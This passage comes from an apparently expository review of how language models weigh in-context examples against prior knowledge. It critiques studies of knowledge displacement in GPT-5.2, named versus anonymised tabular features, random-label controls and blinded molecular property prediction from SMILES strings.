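| Economics | 88.3 | 72.7 | 77.5 | 99.7 |
| Chemistry | 66.0 | 59.8 | 62.2 | 98.9 |
| Physics | 85.0 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 99.4 |
| Biology | 71.2 | 72.5 | 69.2 | 99.2 |
| Geoscience | 55.3 | 68.7 | 66.9 | 98.6 |

Jang and colleagues treat the same-task result as a measure of copying, since the model only has to repeat a procedure, but the result also helps explain the earlier errors. GPT-5.2 had failed every version of the economics task about a new price ratio, with and without bare examples. With same-task solutions, it made only one mistake in 360 economics trials, so it solved at least 29 of the 30 versions of that task. Since it could do the arithmetic, its earlier failures there probably came from using a different formula or convention from the benchmark's. The result also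 shows that ten examples, even long ones, do not necessarily confuse the model.

In the test with sibling solutions, accuracy in economics recovered only partly, from 72.7% to 77.5%, so Jang and colleagues conclude that displacement persists. Even that recovery is uncertain, because it is less than two standard errors if we treat the trials as independent.

The results with sibling solutions are a bigger problem for this conclusion. Sibling solutions contain no solved cases of the task in the question, so the model has no input-output pairs to fit. Accuracy in economics was still 10.8 points lower than without examples, which is over two-thirds of the loss that bare examples caused. Example fitting cannot explain this drop. The model may have borrowed a formula from a sibling task, such as the monopoly price for a question about a Cournot market, or it may have made more mistakes with a longer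 prompt. Either could also have lowered accuracy with the bare examples.

The geoscience results suggest the same thing. Sibling solutions raised accuracy by 11.6 points, nearly as much as bare examples did. Many of the geoscience tasks involve finding the effect of a "shift" in a quantity such as depth, pressure or conductivity. A worked solution to one task could show that the benchmark adds the shift, and the model could then apply that convention to another task while still deriving its answer from the law.

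Jang and colleagues accept that this control does not separate the format of the examples from their content, because the sibling solutions changed the task and the formula as well. Damaging the text would be one way to separate them. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* replaced half of the text in worked mathematics examples with "XXX", and in most settings the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models hardly changed. If damaged sibling solutions still lowered GPT-5.2's economics score by about 11 points, the formulas in them could not be the cause.

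### Learning a made-up relation

Jang and colleagues' boundary test uses six made-up relations to measure how much GPT-5.2 can learn from examples alone. All the relations in the table except the first involve hidden quantities. The figures are accuracy in percent, averaged over three sets of 50 trials.

| How the answer is formed | 5 examples | 10 examples | 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in the inputs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
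| Sum of hidden quantities | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Ratio | 8 | 15 | 10 |
| Harmonic combination | 9 | 15 | 19 |
| Quadratic | 20 | 24 | 19 |
| Exponential | 9 | 5 | 11 |

No set of 50 trials with a hidden relation exceeded 34%. Surprisingly, a plain sum was among the hardest. The difficulty may lie in finding the hidden quantities, since adding them is easy.

In the main experiment, traces labelled as example fitting did much better. In biology 66.3% were correct, and in economics 41.7%, although the economics figure comes from only 12 traces. If GPT-5.2 can rarely learn a hidden relation from ten examples, it is odd that so many of the traces GPT-4o labelled as example fitting were correct.

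Selection could account for much of the gap. GPT-5.2 chose when to fit in the main experiment, and may have done so mostly when the pattern was easy to see, but it had to fit in the boundary test. The tasks also differed. Five of the sixty science tasks have targets that depend linearly on the hidden parameters, and examples raised accuracy on those five from 58.8% to 75.2%. A model can solve some of them by multiplying one visible number by the ratio of two others.

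The familiar words could also have helped. If a problem says that one input is a depth and another a falling time, a model can probably pick which two numbers to divide, even if it never writes down a law. In the boundary test, it would have to find the right combination by trial and error. The renamed science problems partly support this explanation. With ten examples and no familiar words, average accuracy was 29%, closer to the boundary test's 14% than to the 72% on the original problems.

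The labels may also be wrong or misleading. GPT-5.2's solution for the sinking grain looked like a fitted pattern, but its formula followed from the grain's constant speed. If other traces labelled as example fitting also use a law without stating it, their accuracy partly reflects deriving a formula.

The boundary test marks each answer right or wrong, so a close estimate can count as a failure. These results therefore don't show that language models learn almost nothing from examples. Akata and colleagues measured the size of the errors and found that Qwen-3 models predicted unfamiliar functions of four inputs about as well as functions of one. Their models had up to 49 examples and were given the inputs directly. Reporting the size of the errors in the boundary test would show whether GPT-5.2's answers were usually close or far off.

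### Changing the instructions

Jang and colleagues tried four methods to keep the examples from interfering with the model's use of the law, ranging from naming the formula to having the model state it first. All four kept the ten bare examples in the prompt. GPT-5.2 attempted each task 20 times. The table shows its accuracy with ordinary examples, in percent, and how much each method changed it, in percentage points.

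| Subject | Ordinary examples | Formula named | Fitting forbidden | Verification | Formula stated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 72.7 | −4.8 | −3.5 | −9.8 | +2.7 |
| Chemistry | 59.8 | −8.1 | −10.2 | −6.9 | +3.5 |
| Physics | 85.2 | −7.7 | −4.4 | −12.7 | −0.2 |
| Biology | 72.5 | −24.2 | −23.7 | −26.2 | −3.7 |
| Geoscience | 68.7 | +9.2 | +7.6 | +1.7 | +1.3 |

Naming the formula, forbidding fitting and asking for verification each lowered accuracy more than ordinary examples did in every subject except geoscience. This is further evidence that the examples do not simply stop GPT-5.2 from recalling which law to use, because if they did, naming the law would have helped.

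The biology results are hard to explain. Three different instructions lowered accuracy to between 46% and 49%, although the model scored about 71% when it had no examples and derived most of its answers. The verification result is especially strange because the first step was the ordinary prompt with ten examples, which gave 72.5% in the main experiment. If the first answers were equally good here, the second step turned many correct answers into wrong ones, or the scoring missed some correct ones. The model was instructed to give a corrected answer if it disagreed with its first, so a reply that confirmed the first answer might not have repeated the number.

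In geoscience, forbidding the model to fit the examples raised accuracy to 76.3%, from 68.7% with ordinary examples and 55.3% with no examples. So the model seems to have gained something from the examples besides a pattern to fit. It may have used the law for the calculation and the examples to work out the benchmark's conventions. That would also explain why naming the formula worked best in this subject.

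These experiments measure accuracy, not how often the model used each strategy, so they cannot show whether an instruction made it return to deriving formulas. A model that obeyed the prohibition every time could still get many answers wrong. Applying the original trace classification to these runs would at least show whether GPT-5.2 wrote more derivations when told to.

Instructions of this kind have had little effect elsewhere. Ma and colleagues told models to treat variable names as informative, and with five examples the median R² of their predictions rose by only 0.014. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) examines 200 questions that Llama 3.1-70B could answer alone but got wrong after receiving related information. Although instructed to use its own knowledge, the model relied only on the prompt in 93.5% of cases.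 This resembles knowledge displacement, though the prompts contained facts about invented creatures rather than numerical examples.

### The probability of two answers

The strongest of the six controls compares how adding examples to the prompt changes the probabilities of two particular answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so researchers can measure how likely it is to give a certain number without having it write an answer.

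For each problem, Jang and colleagues calculated the answer from the domain's law and the answer from a least-squares fit to the ten examples. They then measured how the examples changed the log-probability of each:

Δℓ(y) = log P(y | problem with ten examples) − log P(y | problem without examples).

A positive value means the examples made the answer *y* more likely. The test used 300 problems and three models with seven or eight billion parameters.

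| Model | Change for the fitted answer | Change for the law's answer | Difference | Problems where the fitted answer gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.37 | −1.70 | 3.07 | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.82 | −1.39 | 4.21 | 89.3% |
| Mistral-7B | +2.77 | −0.89 | 3.66 | 82.7% |

If these are natural logarithms, the average change for Qwen makes the fitted answer about four times as likely and reduces the probability of the law's answer to about 18% of what it was.

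Suppose the law's answer starts with a probability of 2% and the fitted answer with 0.5%. After Qwen's average changes, they would have about 0.4% and 2%. If the examples had only added a second option, which Jang and colleagues call augmentation, the fitted answer could still have risen to 2%, but the law's answer would have stayed at 2%. Under displacement, the fitted answer's probability rises and the law's answer's probability falls. A difference in difficulty between problems cannot produce this pattern, because both measurements use the same problem.

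However, the law's answer is also the correct answer, so anything that makes a model worse at the problem will tend to lower that answer's probability, whether or not the model had been using a law. The measurement also doesn't show that probability moved from one answer to the other. In the illustration, the two answers together start with only 2.5% of the probability, so the law's answer could lose probability to thousands of other numbers while the fitted answer gains it from elsewhere.

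Text in the prompt can have both effects even if the model isn't fitting the examples. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that language models give a higher probability to any token (a word or piece of a word) that has appeared in the prompt, even a random one. Ten example answers contain many digits, so the fitted answer may become more probable because it resembles them. But the examples come from the same law, so the law's answer should become more probable too. Copying alone therefore does not explain why its probability fell.

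Distraction is a plausible cause of some of the fall in the law's answer, but probably a weaker one in models trained to follow instructions. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) put a true but unhelpful statement before a factual question, such as a sentence about Paris before a question about Tokyo. The accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.4% to 44.7%. The accuracy of the instruction-trained version, which Jang and colleagues used for their tests of internal activations, fell only from 79.2% to 73.0%, and the instruction-trained version of Mistral-7B did not get worse.

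Two further conditions would make the result much easier to interpret. One uses ten irrelevant examples in the same format, taken from another task. If the law's answer lost as much probability as before, the loss would not depend on having a pattern to fit.

The other is to keep the real examples but give each set of measurements another case's answer. The prompt would contain the same numbers without the original relation between them. If the original fitted answer still gained as much probability, the model would be responding to familiar digits. If the gain moved to the answer that fits the scrambled examples, that would be good evidence of fitting. Measuring the probability of a third answer, equally far from the truth but predicted by neither method, would show whether wrong answers in general had become more likely.

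Even then, the result would apply only to small models that predict a number directly. GPT-5.2 wrote out its steps before answering, and a change in a model's first guess may not change the answer it reaches after working through the steps.

### Hidden states that move closer together

In the last experiment, Jang and colleagues recorded final-layer activations at the last token of the prompt for models in the same three families. They used 360 problems in each subject, with and without examples, then averaged the activations for each subject and measured the distances between the five averages. If models use different computations to derive formulas in each subject but a common one to fit examples, adding examples should bring the averages closer together.

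In Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, eight of the ten pairs of subjects moved closer together, and in Llama-3.1-8B nine did. The average ratio of the old distance to the new one was between 1.07 and 1.10. Most of the decrease in distance came from pairs that include geoscience. In Qwen, the distance between geoscience and chemistry fell from 73.2 to 58.1, while economics and chemistry moved slightly apart. For the six pairs without geoscience, the average ratio was only about 1.02 in Qwen and Mistral and 1.04 in Llama.

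Jang and colleagues point out that geoscience also had the largest fall in formula derivation. But economics fell almost as much (19.7 points, compared with 20.0 for geoscience), and it hardly moved towards the subjects other than geoscience. The comparison is rough because the strategy shares come from GPT-5.2 and the activations come from other models.

A second measurement fits the explanation even less well. If examples led models to use a common method, we might expect problems within each subject to look more alike too. They did in geoscience, but in the other four subjects their average similarity fell slightly in all three models.

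The prompts themselves could also explain the convergence. In the main experiment, only the prompt with examples ended in "Answer=", which calls for a number in every subject. After the other prompt, the next words might be about supply curves or refraction. If the activation test used the same prompts, the final layer, which determines the next token, would look more alike across subjects simply because the expected output was more alike. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) describes a similar effect. When the prompt contained examples, activations in the later layers turned towards the expected output labels, even when the researchers had replaced those labels with arbitrary symbols.

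Distances between activations can also miss the relation that the examples teach. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) compared three ways of labelling the examples and found that the geometry of the sentences' representations differed little between them and depended mainly on the inputs. Scrambling the answers would therefore be a useful control here as well. If the subjects still converged, their convergence would not be evidence that the models had fitted the examples.

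A linear probe would be a more direct test. In the drug task, researchers could check whether the activations contain the rate constant *k*, which a model needs for the derivation but not for a rough fit. If a probe could read *k* when the prompt had no examples but not when it had them, that would suggest the model had stopped working out *k* when given examples. To show that the model was using *k*, researchers would also have to alter it in the activations and see whether the answer changed as the law predicts. Jang and colleagues also say that establishing a mechanism would require intervening on the activations.

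## Car prices and insurance costs with the names hidden or the answers scrambled

The sixty science problems were each based on a law, but no law gives the price of a used Maserati or someone's medical bills, so a model cannot derive either one. It can still have learned that smokers tend to cost insurers more, and it can combine that knowledge with the examples in the prompt. In *Learning vs Retrieval*, Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2025) tried to measure the contributions of prior knowledge and examples separately by hiding the variable names in some prompts and replacing the answers with random numbers in others.

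### Four kinds of prompt

The study used three datasets. From each, the researchers took 100 cases to use as examples and 300 to test the models on.

| Output to predict | Features | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Indian student's chance of admission to graduate school | Grade average, GRE score, TOEFL score | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| A person's annual medical costs in the US | Smoker or not, body mass index, age | $13,270 | $12,110 |
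| Price of a used Toyota or Maserati in 2019 | City fuel economy, mileage, Toyota or not | $42,279 | $50,015 |

The models were early-2024 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. Each prompt gave 10, 30 or 100 examples with one, two or three features, and the models had to reply with only a number. For comparison, Nafar and colleagues fitted two standard methods to the same examples: ridge regression, a linear fit that keeps its coefficients small, and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

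| Prompt | Variable names | Outputs in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Named features | Real | Real |
| Anonymised features | "Feature 1", "Output" and so on | Real |
| Random outputs | Real | Random numbers |
| No examples | Real | None, but the prompt states the average and standard deviation |

The named and anonymised prompts contain the same numbers, so any difference in error comes from the names. The named and random-output prompts differ only in the outputs, so comparing them shows whether the model uses those outputs. If the model's error on the anonymised prompt is lower than the error from always guessing the average, the model has got useful information from the numbers.

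The prompt with no examples is meant to measure stored knowledge alone, but it also gives away the scale of the answer. In a side test, the researchers asked the models to explain their estimates. GPT-4 reasoned that a Maserati with no miles on it should cost more than average and answered $92,294, which is exactly the average plus one standard deviation. It knew that Maseratis are expensive, but it took the amount from the prompt. (All three models' explanations quote the average car price as $50,014.51 and the standard deviation as $42,279.49, the reverse of the paper's description of the data. If the prompts had them the wrong way round, the stated average was about $7,700 too high.)

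### Hiding the names

Nafar and colleagues show the models' errors only in charts, so the order of the conditions is clearer than the size of the gaps. The models consistently had lower errors when the features were named than when they were anonymised. The advantage was large with 10 examples and had almost disappeared with 100. With 10 or 30 examples, the models that saw names also generally did better than ridge regression and the random forest, but with 100 all the methods had similar errors.

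The names helped because of what they meant. When the researchers replaced them with unrelated names that suited the same values, such as "Married" for "Smoker", the results matched those with no names.

Names made almost no difference to the admissions predictions. Nafar and colleagues suggest this is because the models had seen less data about Indian students. The features may also help explain it, since the three scores rise and fall together, and ten examples are probably enough to show that higher scores mean a better chance.

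Hiding the names does not remove all stored knowledge. With 100 anonymised examples, adding a feature tended to improve the models' predictions even when that feature hardly mattered, and it helped them more than it helped the standard methods. This did not happen with the admissions data. The researchers suspect that the other two datasets were in the models' training data, so a row of numbers without names could trigger a stored answer. The values might also reveal what a column measures, since whole numbers between 18 and 64, for instance, look like ages.

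### Randomising the outputs

The prompts with random outputs gave the worst results. Their errors grew with the number of examples and were largest at 100. Prompt length alone cannot explain this, since 100 examples with real outputs worked well.

The growth in error as examples are added is more informative than the error itself. Suppose a program fits a linear equation to three normally distributed features and random outputs. With 10 examples, its expected squared error is about 1.8 times that of always guessing the average, because it fits the noise. With 100 examples, the noise largely cancels out and the ratio falls to about 1.04. A program that copied the nearest example would have a ratio of about 2 regardless of the number of examples. Neither program gets worse with more random examples, but the language models did. That makes sense if the models started with useful knowledge and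 relied on it less as examples were added, which is how Nafar and colleagues interpret the result.

This is better evidence of a shift than the shrinking advantage of names. The names may stop helping after 100 correct examples only because the examples contain enough information. When the outputs were random, the model's knowledge would still have helped, but the model followed the examples.

The researchers drew the random numbers from a normal distribution with each dataset's average and standard deviation. Unless they discarded negative values, about one in seven of the medical costs and one in five of the car prices would have been below zero. These negative values might affect a model's predictions, as might the missing relation between inputs and outputs. Shuffling the real outputs among the examples would remove the relation without introducing negative values.

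### Why random labels did little harm in classification

An influential earlier study, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), found that it hardly mattered whether the outputs in the examples were correct. Min and colleagues tested models up to the size of GPT-3 on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, usually with 16 examples. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones from the same set, scores fell by an average of only 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Models still scored higher with randomly labelled examples than with none. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores more, by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format.

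Later work qualified this. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports large differences between datasets that the averages did not show. On one hate-speech dataset, accuracy was as much as 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the probability that models gave to the correct label and found that random labels almost always lowered it. They point out that Min and colleagues did not look at probabilities and may have included tasks on which the models were close to guessing. They add that Min and colleagues used a fixed 16 examples, although the harm grows with more, and tested only one model above 20 billion parameters, although larger models react more.

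Accuracy can hide a large effect of random labels. For Llama 2 70B on film reviews, they lowered the average log-likelihood of the correct label by 0.51, which cuts its typical probability by about 40%. If the model had given the correct label a probability of 95%, that would fall to 57%, and the answer would still count as correct. In a numerical task, if an estimate of a smoker's costs moves from $30,000 to $20,000, the whole change shows up in the error.

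With two possible labels, a random label is also correct half the time, whereas a random medical cost is rarely close to the real one. And a model can infer the task from labels such as "positive" and "negative", then classify reviews without learning anything from the pairs. The word "smoker" suggests only that costs will be high, so the model needs the outputs to set the scale.

The two studies also gave their models different information when there were no examples. Nafar and colleagues' prompt still stated the average and standard deviation, so examples with random outputs could add little. In Min and colleagues' tests, even randomly labelled examples showed the model which labels were possible. This may be why models did better with random examples than with none in Min and colleagues' study, but worse in Nafar and colleagues'.

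### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, proposed a distinction that explains much of the disagreement. In task recognition, a model uses the examples to identify a task it has already learned. In task learning, it learns a new relation between inputs and outputs from the examples. To measure recognition, the researchers gave the examples random labels. To measure learning, they removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, so that "positive" might become 1 in one prompt and 0 in another.

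Across 16 classification datasets, recognition worked even in models with 350 million parameters but hardly improved with larger models or more examples, while learning improved with both. With the largest models and 32 examples, arbitrary symbols gave much better results than random labels. So results from small models with few examples will mostly reflect recognition, while results from large models with 100 examples will reflect more learning. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete while a model is being trained, and that stronger competition goes with worse performance when the model is given examples.

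Random outputs are a rather blunt test of learning because they contain no relation to learn. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) distinguishes them from flipped labels, where "hate" consistently becomes "non-hate" and the model has to follow the new rule. A numerical version could use insurance examples in which smokers always pay less. If the model then gave a low estimate for a new smoker, that would suggest it had followed the examples, while a high estimate would suggest it had relied on prior knowledge. Kossen and colleagues found that models only partly follow reversed labels, and that performance levels off before they follow them completely.

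Pan and colleagues caution that apparent learning may be a more advanced form of recognition, in which the model matches the examples to a pattern from its training. This caution applies to numbers too. With the drug readings, for example, a model could recognise an exponential curve without using any knowledge of drugs.

### Results from newer models

Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison of named and anonymised features in November 2026, with 20 datasets and five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They scored predictions by R², where 0 is no better than always guessing the average of the test cases and negative values are worse. As before, names helped more when there were fewer examples, raising the median R² by 0.343 with five examples and by 0.04 with 100. With names and no examples, the median was −0.335, so knowing what the variables meant was not enough for accurate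 predictions.

The language models again did best against standard methods when examples were scarce. Ma and colleagues made this comparison tougher than the earlier one, in which the random forest's trees could make only two successive splits, by tuning their forest and adding stronger competitors. With five examples, the language models still had a median R² of 0.346, against −0.081 for the best three standard methods. The language models were also ahead on all six datasets released after their training ended, so memorized answers probably don't explain the whole advantage.

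Further prompts with five examples show which part of the knowledge helped.

| Names in the prompt | Gain in median R² over no names |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.343 |
| Correct, but with every variable's values rescaled | 0.234 |
| Shuffled among the features | 0.046 |
| Taken from an unrelated field | −0.063 |

About two-thirds of the gain remained when the researchers multiplied each variable by an undisclosed factor. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from knowing which features matter and in which direction, since it did not depend on knowing typical values. Shuffled names, which fit the subject but were attached to the wrong numbers, barely helped.

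Ma and colleagues' formula tasks, such as the one about a beam, included examples that contradicted the names, which comes close to the insurance test where smokers are cheap to insure, though they did not test random outputs. They scored predictions from +1, for following the names, to −1, for following the contradicting examples. When all five examples contradicted the names, the median score was −0.24, compared with −0.86 when the prompt had no informative names, so the names still kept the predictions from following the examples as closely. With 20 contradicting examples, the names had almost no influence.

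The models differed greatly in how much weight they gave the names. On a scale from 0, where the names have no effect, to 1, where the examples have no effect, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.04 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.81. A finding about how some models balance knowledge and examples may therefore not hold for others.

### From average error to a single answer

Suppose hiding the names raises a model's average error on medical costs from $3,000 to $4,000. The $1,000 difference is an average, so it doesn't show how the model reached any particular estimate. The same averages could result from a model that uses the names a little every time, reducing each error by a quarter, or from one that ignores them in three cases out of four and gets the fourth exactly right.

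Nafar and colleagues do calculate a Knowledge Effect Ratio for each case, which is the percentage by which adding names reduces the error. If the true cost is $10,000, the anonymised estimate $14,000 and the named estimate $11,000, the ratio is 75%. But they report the median, which would be 25% for the first model above and zero for the second, even though the second relies heavily on knowledge in some cases. Plotting all 300 ratios would distinguish the two models.

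Even then, an improved estimate could come from a remembered row of the dataset, from general knowledge about smokers, or from a fit in which the model used the names to choose which feature to weight. Outputs can also affect an answer without any fitting. When Nafar and colleagues sorted the examples by output, ascending order raised the predictions and descending order lowered them. They think the models were continuing the sorted pattern. Kossen and colleagues' finding that models give more weight to the examples nearest the question would also explain the result, because ascending order puts the highest outputs there.

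Comparing a model's individual predictions with those of known methods reveals more about its strategy. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026), which rates these abilities much lower than Ma and colleagues do, ranks standard algorithms by how closely their predictions match the language models'. On the insurance data, a researcher could fit ridge regression to the examples in each prompt and check whether it and GPT-4 overestimate and underestimate the same people's costs by similar amounts. Shared mistakes would be better evidence of a linear fit than a similar average error.

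## Molecular properties with information removed step by step

Nafar and colleagues hid the names of their variables, but a model could still recognize the numbers. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, also disguised the numbers, and then the inputs, until a model had only examples in an unfamiliar notation. No short formula exactly gives any of the three molecular properties they tested, so the study mainly tries to separate recalling stored answers, using general knowledge of chemistry and fitting the examples.

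### Molecules written as text

SMILES is a notation for writing a molecule as a string of characters. Letters stand for atoms, and the notation usually leaves out hydrogen, so ethanol is CCO. Benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms, is c1ccccc1. The lower-case letters mark the kind of bonding found in such rings, and the two 1s mark the atoms that join to close the ring. Parentheses enclose side branches and "=" is a double bond, so acetophenone is CC(=O)c1ccccc1.

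| Dataset | Property | Molecules | Source of the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney, or ESOL | Solubility in water, on a logarithmic scale | 1,128 | Measurement |
| Lipophilicity | Preference for octanol, an oily liquid, over water, on a logarithmic scale | 4,200 | Measurement |
| QM7 | Atomisation energy, which relates to splitting a molecule into separate atoms | 6,834 | Quantum-mechanical calculation |

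Busch and colleagues wanted to catch any memorisation, so they chose three datasets that were public before 2018.

They tested nine models, three sizes each of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Each model made predictions with no examples, 60 examples and 1,000 examples. The test set had 1,000 molecules when there were no examples and 150 when there were.

The score is the correlation between the predictions and the true values, given here in percent. It is 100% if the two rise together in a perfect straight line and about zero if they are unrelated. Correlation ignores scale, so a model whose predictions were all ten times too large could still score 100%.

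### Six levels of blinding

Busch and colleagues distinguish four abilities that could produce a good prediction:

- retrieval of the published value
- property knowledge, such as knowing which chemical groups make a molecule soluble
- chemical fitting, which applies general chemistry to the examples
- general fitting, which finds patterns in strings and numbers without any chemistry

Each level of blinding is meant to leave only some of these available.

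| Level | Wording of the task | Target values | SMILES strings | Abilities left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Names the property | Original | Original | All four |
| 2 | "Related to" the property | Transformed | Original | Property knowledge, both kinds of fitting |
| 3 | "Molecular property" | Original | Original | Both kinds of fitting, possibly retrieval |
| 4 | "Molecular property" | Transformed | Original | Both kinds of fitting |
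| 5 | "Sample property", no chemistry | Original | Disguised | General fitting, possibly retrieval |
| 6 | "Sample property", no chemistry | Transformed | Disguised | General fitting |

A prompt with no examples does the opposite of Level 6. It rules out both kinds of fitting and leaves retrieval and property knowledge.

The transformation of the target values reverses their order and stretches them to run from 0 to 100:

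y′ = 100 × (y_max − y)/(y_max − y_min).

If solubilities ran from −10 to 0, benzene's −1.52 would become 15.2 and toluene's −1.98 would become 19.8. A straight line fits the rescaled values exactly as well as the originals, so any loss of accuracy should come from the model no longer recognising the numbers.

The researchers disguised the strings by replacing each symbol with another, using the same substitutions for every molecule. Benzene became "araaaaar". Rings and branches still appear as repeated patterns, but the letters no longer stand for familiar elements.

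Despite the numbering, the levels do not simply remove more information at each step. Level 5 removes the chemistry from the wording and the strings but restores the original target values. It also drops the molecules' names, such as "toluene", which appear in the sample prompts for Levels 1 to 4 even though the paper describes the SMILES string as the only input. A fall in the score between Levels 4 and 5 could therefore have several causes, whereas Levels 1 and 3 differ only in how the prompt describes the property.

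The prompts with examples also tell the model to find similar molecules, rank them by similarity and report a weighted average of their values. Because these instructions call for example fitting at every level, the study shows what information helps a model that has been told to fit, but it cannot show which strategy a model would choose without those instructions.

### What blinding cost the strongest model

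Gemini 2.5 Pro generally had the highest scores. For each level, the table gives the model's correlations with no examples and with 1,000 examples, followed by a simple baseline. All figures are percentages.

| Condition | Solubility | Lipophilicity | QM7 energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 89 | 47 | 55 |
| Level 1 | 96 | 72 | 68 |
| Level 2 | 96 | 57 | 71 |
| Level 3 | 96 | 65 | 66 |
| Level 4 | 96 | 53 | 75 |
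| Level 5 | 93 | 42 | 65 |
| Level 6 | 92 | 35 | 71 |
| Ridge regression on character counts | 89 | 40 | 90 |

Full blinding cut the correlation for lipophilicity from 72% to 35%. The 95% confidence intervals, 62–81% and 22–48%, don't overlap, so the drop is unlikely to be due to which 150 molecules were in the test. Eight of the nine models did worse on lipophilicity at Level 6 than at Level 1, and GPT-5 lost 40 points.

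Neither source of information gets near 72% by itself. Gemini scored 47% on lipophilicity from what it knew and 35% from disguised examples. It seems to have combined the two, perhaps by using chemistry to decide which of the 1,000 molecules were relevant. (The prompt without examples asked for a bare number with no reasoning, so 47% may understate what the model knew.)

Hiding only the property's name made no consistent difference. Across nine models and three datasets, the scores at Levels 1 and 3 were statistically indistinguishable. The models could probably still identify the property from a thousand familiar molecules and their original values.

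Gemini's score on solubility fell only from 96% to 92% under full blinding. Busch and colleagues conclude that Gemini can learn the relation between structure and solubility almost entirely from examples, and they suggest that a score that stays high under blinding "indicates robust reasoning". The last row of the table is a reason to doubt their suggestion about reasoning.

### A baseline that only counts characters

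For the baseline, Busch and colleagues counted how often each character appears in a SMILES string and fitted a ridge regression to the counts, the linear method that Nafar and colleagues also used. The string for acetophenone has six lower-case c's, two capital C's, two 1s, and one each of "O", "=", "(" and ")". The counts leave out the order of the characters, so the regression has no information about which atoms are attached to each other.

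With 1,000 examples, this method reached 89% on solubility, 40% on lipophilicity and 90% on QM7. Busch and colleagues report that no language model clearly outperformed it under full blinding. Gemini came closest, with a three-point lead on solubility, but it was 19 points behind on QM7.

So a score of 92% on disguised solubility data is not evidence that Gemini worked out anything about molecular structure, because weighting character counts would have been nearly enough to reach that score. But the baseline does not show that Gemini counted characters.

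The comparison supports a stronger conclusion where a model scores far above the other methods. At Level 1, Gemini scored 72% on lipophilicity, compared with 40% for counting and 49% for the best version of a nearest-neighbour method, which averages the values of the most similar molecules. Gemini must have used something that these two methods lack, and its score fell to about theirs once the chemistry was hidden.

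QM7 shows why a baseline is useful even when a model does badly. Without it, Gemini's 71% might suggest that the energies are hard to predict from text. In fact there was a simple pattern in the strings that the model only partly used. (This copy of QM7 is unusual, though. The number of atoms other than hydrogen predicts the energy only weakly in it, which Busch and colleagues say is not true of the standard version. Results on it may not carry over to atomisation energies in general.)

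Pairs of molecules whose strings contain the same characters in a different order would be good diagnostic inputs. Propanol is written CCCO and boils at about 97°C, while methoxyethane is written CCOC and boils at about 7°C. A method that only counts characters must predict the same value for both. A model that could predict the direction of such differences from disguised strings would have to be using the order of the characters.

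### When knowledge gets in the way

Blinding sometimes improved predictions. On QM7, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a correlation of about 6% at Level 1 and 44% at Level 6. The confidence interval for the gain runs from 17 to 54 points, so the gain is unlikely to be noise. Busch and colleagues think misleading assumptions about the property interfered with Flash's use of the examples, and that blinding removed this interference.

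The predictions that models made without examples give some support for this. They were often around 100 or had the wrong sign, when the true values lie between about −500 and −2,500. Flash's correlation was −31%, so its predictions tended to fall as the true values rose. One possible reason is that chemists often state atomisation energy as the positive amount of energy needed to pull a molecule apart, whereas this dataset records it as negative. Larger molecules take more energy to pull apart, so a model using the positive convention could rank them backwards.

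However, the transformation may have helped simply because it replaced large negative numbers with numbers between 0 and 100. GPT-5 also did much worse on QM7 with the original values than with the transformed ones, which Busch and colleagues attribute to the awkward scale. For Flash, Level 4 already brought almost the whole gain, 37 points, but Level 4 both hides the property's name and rescales the values, so it doesn't separate the two explanations. Level 2 would separate them better because it rescales the values but still hints at the property, so if most of the gain appears there, the scale was the problem.

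The other sign of interference is that a few examples were often worse than none. Correlations were lower with 60 examples than with no examples in 19 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. The average drop across all 27 was 3.9 points. If examples had no effect and each combination were independently as likely to rise as to fall, 19 or more would fall about 2.6% of the time. Correlations were higher with 1,000 examples than with 60 in 21 of the 27. Busch and colleagues infer that 60 examples are too few to override a model's wrong assumptions but enough to disturb its predictions.

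This looks like the knowledge displacement that Jang and colleagues reported but, as in their study, the prompts differed in their instructions as well as their examples. Only the prompt with examples included an instruction to average the values of similar molecules. This resembles a nearest-neighbour method, which never scored above 81% on solubility, even with 1,000 molecules to choose from. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89% with no examples. A model that already predicted solubility well could therefore lose accuracy by following the instruction to average.

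The coin-toss calculation also overstates the evidence. In each dataset, all nine models were tested on the same 150 molecules with examples and on a different set of 1,000 without them. If the 150 happened to be harder, all nine scores would fall together. Using the same test molecules, and giving the models 60 examples and a plain request for a number, would remove both problems.

### Checking for stored answers digit by digit

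To tell memorised values from ones estimated using knowledge of chemistry, Busch and colleagues checked how many leading digits of the predictions made without examples matched the published values. If the published value is −1.98, a prediction of −1.52 matches the first digit, −1.93 the first two and −1.98 all three.

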